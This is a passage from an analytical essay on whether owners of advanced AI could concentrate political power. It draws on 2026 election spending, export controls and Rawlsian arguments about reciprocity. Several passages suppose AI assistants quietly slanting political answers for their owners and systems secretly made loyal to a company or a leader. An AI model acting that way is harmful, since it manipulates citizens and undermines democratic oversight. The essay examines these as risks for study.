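These replies weaken the claim that the affluent rule America, but they are less reassuring about advanced AI. A household at the 90th percentile had an income of about $146,000 in 2012. People at that level are mostly well-paid professionals who live largely on their salaries and want many of the same things as people on middle incomes. Someone who lives on the returns from AI while everyone else's share of income shrinks would have less in common with those people, most obviously on taxes. The near-even results also come from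 mild disagreements, with an average gap of about 11 percentage points between the groups. Nobody has data on a rich democracy in which a small group owned most of the productive economy and disagreed sharply with everyone else about what to do with it.

European studies suggest that campaign money only partly explains why policy favors the rich. In *Not just money* (2021), Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer compared public opinion with political decisions in Germany between 1980 and 2013. Decisions matched the opinions of the better-off much more closely than those of the poor, even though German parties receive public funding and campaigns are cheap by American standards. *Unequal Policy Responsiveness in the Netherlands* (Schakel, 2021) found a similar pattern. But *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, Persson and Sundell's comparison of many countries, found only a small advantage. If the advantage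 doesn't depend mainly on donations, strict limits on campaign spending would leave part of it in place. The advantage might come from the social background of legislators, lower turnout among the poor, or the state's need for private investment.

### The AI industry in the 2026 midterm elections

The American elections of November 2026 were the first in which AI companies and their investors spent heavily. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the total at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. Most of the money came from two networks with opposing aims. *Leading the Future* and *Public First*, two pages of a tracker that the writer Molly White runs at Citation Needed, list the networks' donors and targets. The Public First figures run only to October.

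| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, investors ($50 million); OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25 million) | Anthropic and some of its staff |
| Aim | Light regulation, and one federal rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Spending on candidates | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races |
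| Largest target | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. He sought the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress and lost in June. Estimates of the money supporting him depend on which groups are counted. Stan puts Public First's share at about $15 million, and Fortune (2026) puts the total from groups that favour AI safety rules at $19 million.

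Leading the Future could call this a success, since one of its aims, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), was to punish lawmakers who write state AI rules. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the money may have helped to end one candidacy without producing a legislator who wanted weaker rules. It is unknown whether legislators in other states will now hesitate to sponsor a bill like the RAISE Act.

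After June the industry became cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

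The networks' overall win rates are not very informative, because a group can raise its rate by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The crypto and AI industries together did worse in the general election, where their candidates lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to produce a result, according to White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. Safe-seat donations aren't necessarily wasted, though, because a legislator who never needed the money may still take the donor's calls.

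Rich individuals had similar trouble. Steinhorn's *Elon Blew Half a Billion Dollars on Nothing* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose companies develop the Grok models, spent $446 million and that only one of his candidates won in 21 races. Opposition to the industry had also become a campaign theme. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, compared with two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against these companies and has an interest in calling the theme a winner, but candidates are unlikely to have paid for so many advertisements that they expected to fail.

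This result counts against the idea that AI owners can already choose who sits in Congress, but it doesn't show that AI money cannot win elections. The whole $79 million was about one nineteen-thousandth of Anthropic's value at its flotation, so the industry could have spent far more. However, the advertising failed mainly because voters disliked what they associated with it, and a larger budget might have made that worse. The result is weaker evidence about lobbying, which attracts little attention and takes place between elections. Tech Oversight points out that the 2025 budget gave the technology industry the research tax breaks it had sought for years, although manufacturers wanted them too.

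The battle over Bores also shows that AI owners do not have one political programme. Their division gives lawmakers some protection, because a legislator who offends one network may get help from the other. That protection might not survive a proposal to tax AI profits heavily, since companies that disagree about safety rules could still all oppose the tax.

Competition between the networks doesn't make either of them accountable to voters. Anthropic has given $40 million in two donations to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the Public First network, and Anthropic (2026) states that neither may be used to influence any candidate's election. But Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* explains that the nonprofit also passes money to super PACs and doesn't have to name its donors. Restricting Anthropic's money has limited effect if it frees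 other money for campaigning. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by the end of June, so about $60 million had come from other donors. Leading the Future has an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, that can also keep its donors secret.

### When the state depends on AI companies

Business can influence a government without spending anything on politics. If a finance minister expects a new tax to drive factories abroad, she may abandon it before any company complains. The political scientist Charles Lindblom called this the privileged position of business in *Politics and Markets* (1977). Officials need private investment because voters punish them for unemployment, so they try to keep investors happy. Governments that compete for data centres face the same pressure.

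In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) explains how this ordinary dependence could become much deeper. He presents this as a "tail risk", an unlikely outcome that deserves attention because it would be so bad. In his scenario, governments desperate for growth and afraid of foreign rivals exempt AI companies from many normal rules. With lighter regulation and state backing, the companies can raise money more cheaply than other firms. They buy energy suppliers, chip makers and land, and the exempt part of the economy grows at the expense of the regulated part.

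Their customers then become dependent too. For example, if an insurer dismisses its claims staff and rebuilds its operations around one AI system, the supplier can raise the price until the insurer is only slightly better off staying than leaving. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Carvalho thinks a few AI companies acting together could take much of the profit of whole industries this way.

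In Carvalho's account, the state also comes to depend on the AI sector for security and revenue. AI systems may help to design weapons and will need protection from foreign spies, so AI companies and security agencies grow closer until the boundary between them disappears. People who lose their jobs stop paying income tax and start needing welfare payments, so the government has to "strike a deal" with the AI sector to finance its basic functions. In return, the sector gains a say in what the government finances.

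To see how the tax base could change, suppose a government taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15%, and capital's share of national income rises from 40% to 87%, as in the earlier example with an elasticity of 2.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from wages, as % of national income | 18.0 | 3.9 |
| Tax from capital, as % of national income | 6.0 | 13.1 |
| Total tax, as % of national income | 24.0 | 17.0 |
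| Part of all tax that owners of capital pay | 25% | 77% |

To keep total tax at 24% of income, the government would have to raise the tax rate on capital from 15% to about 23%. The increase would fall on the people who by then provided most of its money and could perhaps move some of their business elsewhere.

But the same example assumed that output grew 21-fold. Even at the old tax rates, revenue would be about 15 times as large. The government could easily pay pensions at their old level, and it could refuse a bad deal. The fiscal part of Carvalho's account therefore works only if automation brings little growth, or if public costs rise almost as fast as output. He expects weak growth in his scenario because he thinks people's skills could collapse once AI gives them less reason to learn. That claim is more speculative than the shift in the tax base.

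Carvalho's most distinctive claim is that AI companies could gain political power by controlling access to their systems. If AI does most of an economy's cognitive work, withdrawing it can have the effect of a general strike. Carvalho imagines companies withdrawing AI from whole countries and punishing particular organisations with worse service. A newspaper that annoyed its supplier might find its AI research assistant slower and less reliable, and would struggle to prove that this was deliberate. Oil companies and banks have also had the power to refuse customers, but a single AI supplier might serve an organisation's lawyers, accountants, programmers and researchers all at once.

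This form of power depends heavily on how much competition AI suppliers face. Carvalho acknowledges that if anyone could run highly capable AI cheaply, nobody could coerce others by denying them access, but adds that power could then move to companies that sell applications built on the models, as it moved to Google and Amazon after the early internet boom. At present, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, so a company or country that lost its supplier could usually fall back on an open-weight model if it had the chips to run it. It might suffer serious disruption for a while, but the supplier would also lose a customer.

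### What citizens read and hear

Newspaper owners have long tried to influence elections, and social media companies decide which posts their users see. AI changes this form of influence because an assistant can give each person a different answer in private. Rivals can quote a newspaper's dishonest editorial the next day, but if an assistant slightly exaggerates the harm of a proposed tax on AI companies, and only to undecided voters, critics may never see the conversations.

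An owner could order such a bias, or a company could train its models to be cautious about criticism of its business and get a broader slant than it intended. People might also come to rely on AI to interpret political events moving too quickly for them to follow. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, gives this last possibility a lot of weight in her interview with 80,000 Hours. She worries that people would not understand what was happening in time to stop a concentration of power, either because change was so fast or because powerful groups were deliberately confusing them. That would weaken the usual reply to such fears, which is that nearly everyone would oppose concentrated power and work together to stop it.

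Carvalho describes a subtler danger, in which AI distracts people more than it persuades them. Films, games and companions made to each person's taste could compete with politics for their attention. Television prompted similar fears, and democracies survived it, but television could not adapt to each viewer.

The events of 2026 are evidence against strong claims about the political power AI companies have now. Their assistants already answer a huge number of questions, yet the companies have not persuaded the public to welcome data centres, though they may not have tried to use their assistants for this. Deliberate manipulation would also be commercially risky, because customers who discovered it could switch to a rival. Being able to switch would protect customers less if all the major assistants had the same bias, which is quite possible where their owners share an interest.

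### Replacing workers, officials and soldiers

Rulers and rich people have never been able to do much alone. A king needed soldiers to fire when ordered, officials to collect taxes, and peasants to grow food. Each of these groups could refuse, which limited what the king could order.

Carvalho uses this fact to explain why European elites shared power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Riots and strikes threatened their safety and stopped their factories, so they accepted wider voting rights and transfers of wealth. Industrial owners also needed healthy and educated workers, which gave them a selfish reason to support public schools and medicine. If machines can do the work, strikes no longer stop production and owners lose that selfish reason. Unlike his argument about access, this one does not require monopoly, because a thousand competing factory owners with robots would need workers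 no more than one owner would.

Carvalho gives an extreme example. A family that owns a car factory today sells cars, pays wages and buys food, and the government taxes all these transactions. With good enough robots, the family could convert the factory to make robot servants, grow its own food and stop trading with the rest of society, leaving no transactions to tax. This part is less convincing, because the household would still need minerals, chips and energy from somewhere, and the government could tax its land. But an owner could lose interest in the quality of the local school without becoming fully self-sufficient.

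Hadshar describes the same change from the worker's side. Labour is valuable, and nobody can take it from a worker as they could take land or savings. Even a poor worker can withhold it. She also thinks AI will make it far easier to turn money into work. A billionaire who wants ten thousand people to carry out a political project has to find, persuade and manage them, and some will object or tell a journalist. With AI he could pay for more computing capacity instead, though he would still face shortages of chips and electricity.

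Coups have also been difficult because officials and soldiers might refuse to take part. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* warns that the threat of mutiny could disappear if armies rely on autonomous weapons that follow any order. Software could also make protesters easier to control. Carvalho cites research that found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology in response to unrest, and that these purchases reduced the unrest.

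AI owners wouldn't automatically gain from all these changes. An employer who replaces strikers with AI gains power as an owner. But if a president replaces reluctant officials with AI, the president gains the power as head of government, and the company that supplies the systems would share in it only if it could threaten to switch them off or had secretly made them loyal to itself. The loss of human refusal therefore supports the general fear of concentrated power more strongly than it supports premise 2.

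### Elections that no longer decide much

In Hadshar's scenario, the United States still holds elections after AI has automated nearly all work. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems. Large technology companies run these systems, which favour candidates the companies like. Since nobody has a job, the candidates compete by offering larger payments from the state, and the most generous one wins. People are getting richer and see little reason to complain. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and influence what the public believes.

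In this scenario, citizens keep the right to vote but lose influence over which questions an election settles. Even in a close, honestly counted election with high turnout, they can choose between two sizes of monthly payment but cannot decide whether to let the same companies run the next generation of AI. Hadshar does not expect countries like the United States to take away the right to vote. She does not expect mass poverty there either, since she thinks governments will probably redistribute some of the gains.

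One objection is that democracies already give political rights to people who don't work. Pensioners have great political influence in most rich countries even though they cannot strike. Hadshar accepts that beliefs about human equality matter, but doesn't think they are strong enough to rely on. Only a minority of the world's people live in democracies, AI could change political beliefs quickly, and it would be unwise to depend on the good intentions of whoever ended up in charge. Pensioners are also an imperfect test, because most of them once worked, most have relatives who still do, and politicians can seek their votes without anyone else's permission. But their example does show that people can have power through voting without working, as long as winning an election still gives control of the government.

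The scenario also has a weak point in how candidates are chosen. If a party let companies select its candidates, a rival could campaign on a promise to stop them, as many candidates did in 2026. For the scenario to work, AI systems would have to keep such rivals off the ballot or hide them from voters, or voters would have to stop caring. Hadshar herself says she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range, if AI stopped improving at its present level.

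### Companies, voters and the state in 2026

Two events in 2026 seem to show that AI owners are weaker than premise 2 implies. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. A presidential order that month had described government access to new models as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

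Stan reports that in November, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Opponents worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution. The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota.

The June episode is strong evidence that an AI company cannot simply defy the American government. Anthropic was one of the most valuable private companies in the world, yet it withdrew its best products. If an AI company could already win such a dispute by denying access to its models, this would have been an obvious time to do so. Instead, the government cut the company off from its own customers. Anthropic got its models back in less than three weeks, but that doesn't show who made the concessions.

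The ballots are evidence that citizens can obstruct AI owners at particular places, even if they have no influence over the models, because data centres need land, power and permits. But a company that loses a vote in one town can often build in another, and none of these measures changed who owns AI or who receives its income. Voters also had an unusually easy target, since a data centre is large, noisy and nearby. A depreciation rule in the tax code is much harder to notice, and Culpepper (2011) argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* that business does best on issues that the public is not watching. Gioino (2026) reports in *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* that a California proposal for a wealth tax was trailing in the count on the same November night, even as billionaires' favoured candidates lost elsewhere.

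So owners lost to voters on a visible local issue and to the executive on a matter of national security. Neither defeat means they lack influence over taxes, property or competition law, which matter more for premise 2. The defeats also have different implications for democracy. The ballots moved decisions from companies to citizens, whereas the export controls moved a decision from a company to the executive, without a public vote and, as far as anyone outside the government could tell, without settled rules. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

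If AI owners include everyone with effective control over advanced models, a government that can order a model off the market is partly an AI owner. This does not support premise 2 in its original form, because distribution is no longer unregulated when a state decides who may sell or use AI, and the resulting concentration of power would have a different cause. But it does mean that citizens gain little from companies being weak if an unaccountable executive takes over the power the companies lose.

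Companies and the executive can also be allies. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (April 2026) reported that Innovation Council Action, a group backed by the White House adviser David Sacks, planned to score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to help decide whom to support or oppose. A legislator who wanted stricter rules for AI would then risk offending both the president and the industry's donors.

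## What reciprocity means when many people's work is no longer needed

Premise 3 is that terms of cooperation set under great inequality fail reciprocity. Philosophers use "reciprocity" for at least three things: a bargain from which each side gains, terms that free and equal citizens could reasonably accept, and people's habit of treating others as others treat them. While most people's work is valuable, it rarely matters which of these a writer means. For example, an employer who cheats his staff gives them a reason to leave, treats them unfairly and makes them angry. When one side no longer needs the other, an arrangement can be reciprocal in one sense but not in another.

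### An owner who needs nothing from her neighbour

Suppose a woman and her neighbour can produce goods worth 60 and 20 a year if they work separately, and 120 if they work together. Cooperation then creates a surplus:

120 − (60 + 20) = 40

Now she acquires AI systems and robots that make everything she wants. She can produce 1,000 without him, and he can still produce 20 without her. Her machines can do everything he can, so together they would produce only 1,020, and the surplus is zero.

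Some philosophers think of justice as mutual advantage, a set of rules that each party accepts because they make that party better off. The philosopher David Gauthier developed this idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His rational bargainers each give up the same proportion of the most they could have hoped to gain. In the example, each could hope for at most the whole surplus of 40, so each concedes half, which leaves her with 80 and her neighbour with 40. Once she has the machines, there is no surplus to bargain over, and he goes back to 20 in a society that produces more than eight times as much as before. Gauthier adds that nobody may gain by making others worse off than they would have been without that person, so she may not take her neighbour's land or poison his well. But he would have had 20 without her, so under this rule she does him no injustice by refusing to deal with him.

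David Hume accepted a conclusion of this kind in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures who live among people but are so weak that they can never resist or make anyone feel their resentment. Hume thought common humanity would oblige people to treat these creatures gently, but that people would owe them nothing as a matter of justice. The neighbour's position is similar, except that he is weak because of what somebody else owns.

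For Rawls, by contrast, reciprocity means that "everyone benefits judged with respect to an appropriate benchmark of equality" (*Political Liberalism*, page 17). *Reciprocity* (2014), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, places this idea between altruism, which aims only at the general good, and mutual advantage, which measures gains from wherever people happen to start. On Rawls's view, the 20 that the neighbour could produce alone is therefore the wrong starting point for measuring the neighbour's gain.

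Suppose an equal division would give the owner so little reason to maintain her machines that total output fell to 400. A moderate tax would discourage her less.

| Arrangement | Owner | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Each keeps what they can produce alone | 1,000 | 20 |
| Equal division | 200 | 200 |
| Moderate tax on the machines | 700 | 250 |

Both people do better under the tax than under equal division. The difference principle selects the tax because it leaves the poorer person with more than any other option would. Rawls wrote in section 17 of *A Theory of Justice* that this principle "expresses a conception of reciprocity". The owner may be much richer than her neighbour, but only under rules that also leave him better off than equal division would.

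The political philosopher G. A. Cohen would have asked why she needs 700 to keep the machines running. He argued that talented people who demand very high pay for ordinary work don't really accept the difference principle, even if a government is wise to pay them. His objection applies rather well to AI owners, who can't say, as a surgeon can, that the work is exhausting, because their machines do it. She could reply that she risks her capital, and that the government cannot know how small a return she would accept. That is a practical reason to let her keep a large share, but it doesn't show that she deserves it.

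Rawls later stated a political version of the same idea, the criterion of reciprocity. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), he required people who propose basic terms of cooperation to think it reasonable for others to accept those terms as free and equal citizens, "not as dominated or manipulated". If the owner offers 21 and her neighbour accepts because he would otherwise have 20, his agreement does not show that the terms are fair. Premise 3 relies on this criterion. Terms can fail the criterion even when everyone gains from them, so rising incomes alone would not refute the premise.

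The last sense of reciprocity is psychological. In section 75 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls described the tendency to answer in kind as "a deep psychological fact". People usually like those who have helped them and resent those who have harmed them. The owner has received nothing from her neighbour, so she has no kindness to return. If she sends him a food parcel every week, he may be grateful, or he may feel humiliated because he can never send one back. If the government taxes her to support him, she may resent it.

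None of these reactions determines what either person owes the other. They matter more for premise 4, because how institutions treat people affects whether people support them.

If reciprocity means mutual advantage, the neighbour has no complaint of justice, so premise 3 fails in this case. On Rawls's reading he does have a complaint, provided that fairness is still required between two people who no longer produce anything together. Rawls wrote about fair terms of *cooperation*, and an owner could object that she and her neighbour have stopped cooperating.

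### The circumstances of justice

Rawls took from Hume the idea that justice has a point only under certain conditions. Section 22 of *A Theory of Justice* calls these the circumstances of justice, the conditions that make human cooperation "both possible and necessary". In these circumstances, many people share a territory at the same time. Their powers are similar enough that "no one among them can dominate the rest", and others acting together can block anyone's plans. Resources are moderately scarce, so people gain by cooperating, but life is not so harsh that joint ventures fail.

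If AI owners stopped needing other people's work, mutual dependence would be the first condition of reciprocity to fail. Dependence would become one-sided, because other people would still need things the owners have, or at least the land and energy that the owners' machines use. Owners might also keep trading chips and minerals with one another, so a small group could have an active economy, with ordinary commercial honesty among its members, and not need anyone outside it.

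Scarcity would probably last in some form, since machines need land, energy and materials, but it would no longer affect everyone alike. Someone who owned the machines could have all she wanted while her neighbour went hungry. Rawls set aside extreme scarcity because fruitful cooperation breaks down when there is too little for everyone. That reason doesn't apply when people go hungry because of how a very large output is divided.

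Rough equality of power is harder to assess. Rawls required only that nobody could dominate everyone else, so some people could still be stronger than others. A self-sufficient owner could still lose an election, a court case or a struggle with the police. If her neighbours could block the roads and cost her 300 a year, she would have a selfish reason to pay them less than 300 to keep the roads open. They would then have a claim based on mutual advantage, although its size would depend on how much damage they could do. Rough equality fails only if her machines can also protect her from everyone else, which would require autonomous weapons or control of the state. It is therefore much less dangerous for owners to stop needing other people's work than for them to also stop needing human soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order.

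Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, raise a similar problem about non-human parties. They consider future AI systems with a sense of justice and a conception of the good, the two "moral powers" that Rawls thought sufficient for political personhood. They don't think current systems have these powers. But a system that did could copy itself easily, last indefinitely, and run on computing capacity and energy, so it might not be roughly equal to humans or dependent on them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar read Rawls's circumstances of justice as an explanation of why self-interested people would accept the demands of justice at all. They recall Aristotle's remark that gods do not need to live in the city, and suggest that without these circumstances, even agents capable of fair cooperation might have no reason to enter into it.

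A human owner's position is less extreme. She has one body and one lifetime, and other people can understand what her life is like. But like the artificial person, she has access to as many workers as her computers can run, so she could be almost as independent of other people's work without being a new kind of person.

If Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right about what the circumstances explain, a self-sufficient owner would lose her selfish reason for accepting fair terms, but not necessarily her moral reason. They use another of Cohen's arguments, that any principle that depends on facts rests on a deeper principle that doesn't. The rule "visit your grandmother on Sundays", for example, may depend on the fact that she is lonely then. If she moves in with friends, the rule lapses, but you still have a duty to care about her loneliness. In the same way, a principle for dividing the products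 of joint work may not fit a society with little joint work, even though the underlying belief that people are free and equal remains. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suspect that Rawls's principles would need replacing in a society of human and artificial persons, but don't offer replacements. The principles are less likely to need replacing in a society of only humans, because the neighbour still has both moral powers and the needs that Rawls had in mind.

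There is also reason to doubt that the owner has stopped cooperating. Her machines belong to her because other people recognise her title to them. If her neighbour took one of her robots, she would expect the police to bring it back and the courts to take her side. So she relies on him to obey the property laws, even if she never buys anything from him. She could use robot guards to keep him out instead, but then her wealth would rest on force, and she could hardly claim that he had accepted the terms.

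A libertarian would answer that this is very thin cooperation. The neighbour respects the owner's property, she respects his, and neither owes the other anything more. But the rules protect 1,000 for her and 20 for him, and the two disagree about whether the rules should do so. She can't settle that disagreement by pointing out that she obeys the rules too. This reply seems to me enough to show that fairness applies to the owner, though not that she owes exactly what the difference principle would require.

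### People who cannot contribute

Long before AI became a concern, philosophers debated what is owed to people with nothing to trade, mostly in connection with severe disability. *Justice and Reciprocity* (Lister 2010) reviews that debate. In 1990 Allen Buchanan objected that a theory based on reciprocity offers only charity to people who cannot make a net contribution to production. Brian Barry thought the objection held even against people who value reciprocity for its own sake, because returning like for like still excludes anyone who has nothing to return. *Liberal Dependency Care Versus Subject-Centered Liberal Justice* (Wolf 2023) traces the exclusion to Rawls's use of Hume's conditions for justice. If these conditions frame the original position, nobody there represents people who need care all their lives.

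Advanced AI would greatly increase the number of people who are unable to contribute. Rawls could treat such people as an exception to deal with later, but that approach would be odd if they made up most of the population.

Buchanan also noticed that the ability to contribute depends partly on how a society organises its work. Schmidtz (2012), in *The Limits of Reciprocity*, quotes Buchanan's complaint that justice as reciprocity provides no way to assess whether the choice of a framework for cooperation is just. A man who cannot read may be a good farmer in a village but unemployable in a city of offices. Likewise, a bookkeeper contributes until firms automate bookkeeping. If only contributors had claims of justice, the people who decided what to automate would also decide who had such claims. A defender of premise 3 should therefore not make a citizen's standing depend on the market value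 of her work.

Samuel Freeman, a leading interpreter of Rawls, replied that the critics had misread Rawls. The parties in the original position bargain for their own side, but they are only a device for thinking about justice, and the citizens who use it need not be selfish. By mutual advantage, Rawls meant benefit compared with a fair baseline, like the 200 in the example and not the 20. Rawls also held that people owe justice to anyone capable of a sense of justice, whether or not that person can retaliate or be useful. On pages 505–506 of *A Theory of Justice*, he treated this capacity as sufficient but did not insist that it was necessary.

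Freeman handles the costs of disability with an idea borrowed from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. We ask how much insurance people would buy if they all faced the same risk of becoming disabled, then set taxes and benefits to match. The same method works for automation if we ask what people would pay, before anyone knew who would own the machines, to insure against their skills becoming worthless.

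Lister thinks these replies have merit but don't address the underlying problem. Rawls also wrote, on page 270, that "each person's willingness to contribute is contingent upon the contribution of others". If that condition limits the basic principles of justice to people who contribute, then an insurance scheme added at a later stage looks ad hoc, because it gives the right answer without a basis in the theory.

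Lister's own solution is to distinguish people who can't contribute from people who won't. He argues that we share fairly with others so that we can relate to each other as equals, each recognising the other as one. A person who can't do her part isn't denying anyone that recognition, as someone who refuses would be, so she has as good a claim to a share as anyone. On this view, the condition Rawls described applies to people's attitudes, not their output.

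This fits a displaced worker well. An accountant whom AI has put out of work still has a sense of justice, still obeys the law, and may be applying for jobs every week. In a similar case about rich and poor countries, Lister says that what matters is whether the poor would share fairly if they were the rich ones. The same question applies to the owner's neighbour. If he would have paid the tax had he owned the machines, the owner has no grounds for refusing to pay it.

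Nobody can see what the neighbour would have done in the owner's place. Lister relies on institutions to provide that assurance, since a tax on whoever owns the machines binds the neighbour in advance as much as it binds the owner. Where no such law exists, Lister thinks an individual has no duty to share equally on her own. The owner must still save her neighbour from starving, because duties of aid don't depend on reciprocity, and she must help to establish fair institutions if she can do so without too great a sacrifice. An AI owner who gave generously to charity while lobbying against the tax might give more than she was obliged to, but she would be failing in her duty to help establish fair institutions.

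Lister accepts that if justice is a relationship of this kind, we can owe only humane treatment, not justice, to beings wholly incapable of a sense of justice, so Hume's conclusion still holds for some beings. This is a difficulty for the view in the case of people with the most severe mental disabilities, but not in the case of people who have lost only their jobs.

### People who choose not to contribute

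The opposite worry is that people who live on the returns from AI without working are free riders. Rawls had some sympathy with this. In 1974 the economist Richard Musgrave pointed out that the difference principle seemed to favour people who chose leisure over income, because it counted the income they gave up but not the leisure they gained. Rawls answered in a footnote in *Political Liberalism* (pp. 181–182), reproduced by BIEN, an international basic income network. He proposed counting leisure as a primary good. People unwilling to work would have a standard working day of extra leisure, which he stipulated was worth as much as all the primary goods of the least advantaged. He concluded that people who surf all day off Malibu "must find a way to support themselves".

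If the poorest workers earn 30,000 for an eight-hour day, a surfer with no income counts as equally well off, because his eight extra hours of leisure are worth 30,000 by stipulation. He therefore has no claim to public money.

Automation undermines this calculation. If the standard working day shrinks to one hour, the surfer has only one extra hour of leisure, and it is hard to believe that hour is worth a whole livelihood. If there are no jobs, there is no standard working day, so he has no more leisure than anyone else. Rawls was also writing about people *unwilling* to work, and Van Parijs and Vanderborght (2019), in *Ethically Justifiable, Economically Sustainable, Politically Achievable?*, note that it is already difficult to separate them from people who are unable to work. With no jobs to offer, an official could not even try to tell an accountant who longs to work from a surfer who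 is happy not to.

In an economy that still needs some workers, it remains disputed whether people who choose not to work should receive an income. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs (1991), in *Why Surfers Should Be Fed*, argued that they should. He imagines two people, Crazy, who wants a high income and loves to work, and Lazy, who wants little and prefers the beach. They own an island with ten fields and take five each. Lazy farms one of his and rents the other four to Crazy. Lazy does no work for the rent, but he is living on his own share of the island rather than on Crazy's labour. Van Parijs extends the argument to jobs. Good jobs are scarce and often pay more than employers would need to offer to fill them, so the people who hold them receive a kind of rent, which a government could tax and divide equally.

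Critics deny that Lazy is entitled to the rent. Allègre's *Should Surfers Own the Fruits of Paradise?* argues that an equal share of natural resources gives a person the right to use them but not the right to what others produce with them, so Lazy gets nothing from fields he doesn't farm. The Dutch philosopher Gijs van Donselaar regards the surfer as an exploiter whom society may at best tolerate. In his view, Lazy benefits from Crazy's existence but makes Crazy worse off by collecting money for fields he never wanted to farm.

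Allègre's distinction is difficult to apply to AI. A person with a right to use some computing capacity could tell an AI system to earn him a living, and giving that instruction might take a minute. It would be strange if his claim to the income depended on that minute. Van Donselaar's complaint is harder to answer, because a taxed owner is worse off than she would be if her neighbour did not exist. But the comparison assumes that she would then be entitled to everything, including the land and energy he might have used.

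Van Parijs and Vanderborght go further and argue that most income in rich countries is a gift, because today's workers and investors benefit from science, tools and institutions that earlier generations created. They say their case doesn't depend on robots taking everyone's job. Advanced AI would still be an unusually clear example, since developers train models on text that millions of people wrote for other purposes. The owners can reply that anyone could have used the text and that they built the models. That seems a good reason to reward them, but a weaker reason to give them and their heirs all of the income for ever.

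This argument supports premise 3 only if reciprocity is understood in Rawls's broader sense, in which the question is whether the neighbour could reasonably accept the rules. Van Parijs and Vanderborght use a narrower sense, matching benefits to contributions. They apply it only to cooperative justice, which concerns particular joint projects such as a family meal or a street party. Distributive justice concerns people's basic entitlements, which in their view depend on equal opportunity instead. They concede that the boundary between the two needs work, because producing goods for a market is also a form of cooperation. If they are right, the neighbour has a claim on the machines, but it isn't based on reciprocity in their sense.

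Stuart White, a political theorist at Oxford, began as a critic of unconditional income but has moved closer to its supporters. His principle of fair reciprocity, as the Citizen's Income Trust summarises it, is that people who enjoy a high minimum share of the benefits of social cooperation owe a contribution in return. In White's *The Civic Minimum* (2003), however, the principle applies where institutions are sufficiently just. If a few families own the machines and everyone else lives on what those families allow them, it is much harder to justify demanding that the poor contribute.

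White also concedes that his objection hardly applies to an income funded from natural resources and past wealth. According to *Reciprocity and the Guaranteed Income*, he thought these assets were too small to fund an adequate income, but advanced AI could change that. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 2, total capital income rose 46-fold from 40% of the original national income. If natural resources and inherited wealth provide a quarter of capital income both before and after, the income from them grows from 10% of the original national income to about 4.6 times the whole of it. Their share could fall if most of the new capital consisted of recently built data centres, but even a fortieth would equal 46% of the original national income.

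In *Reconsidering the Exploitation Objection to Basic Income* (2006), White finds three replies to the objection powerful in combination. The first is the point about inherited assets. The second is that an unconditional income may prevent more unfairness than it causes, for instance by letting people refuse exploitative jobs. The third is that it gives something back to people who do unpaid work, such as caring for relatives. White rejects a fourth reply, which appeals to an ideal of the good life, and he still thinks there might be other reasons of justice for attaching conditions to the income.

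Segall's *Unconditional welfare benefits and the principle of reciprocity* (2005) rejects the work requirement more directly. It argues that what people must return depends on which theory of distributive justice is correct, so reciprocity alone can't establish a duty to work. Lister disagrees about the surfer. In *Reconsidering the reciprocity objection to unconditional basic income* (2020), he observes that if reciprocity were only a duty to return benefits received, people could ask to give up the benefit and owe nothing. He thinks the objection works only if reciprocity limits what others must do for the surfer in the first place. On this view, they need not share with someone who could do his part and won't, but the accountant still has a claim.

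People can also do their part outside paid work, by raising children, caring for their parents, serving on juries or running football clubs, and most would have more time for this if machines did their jobs. But losing paid work could still matter to a Rawlsian. *Can Political Liberals Have a Coherent Position on AI and Work?* (Place, 2025) connects work with the moral powers and favours a social minimum, a voice for workers and the chance to own property jointly, so that people keep a range of options.

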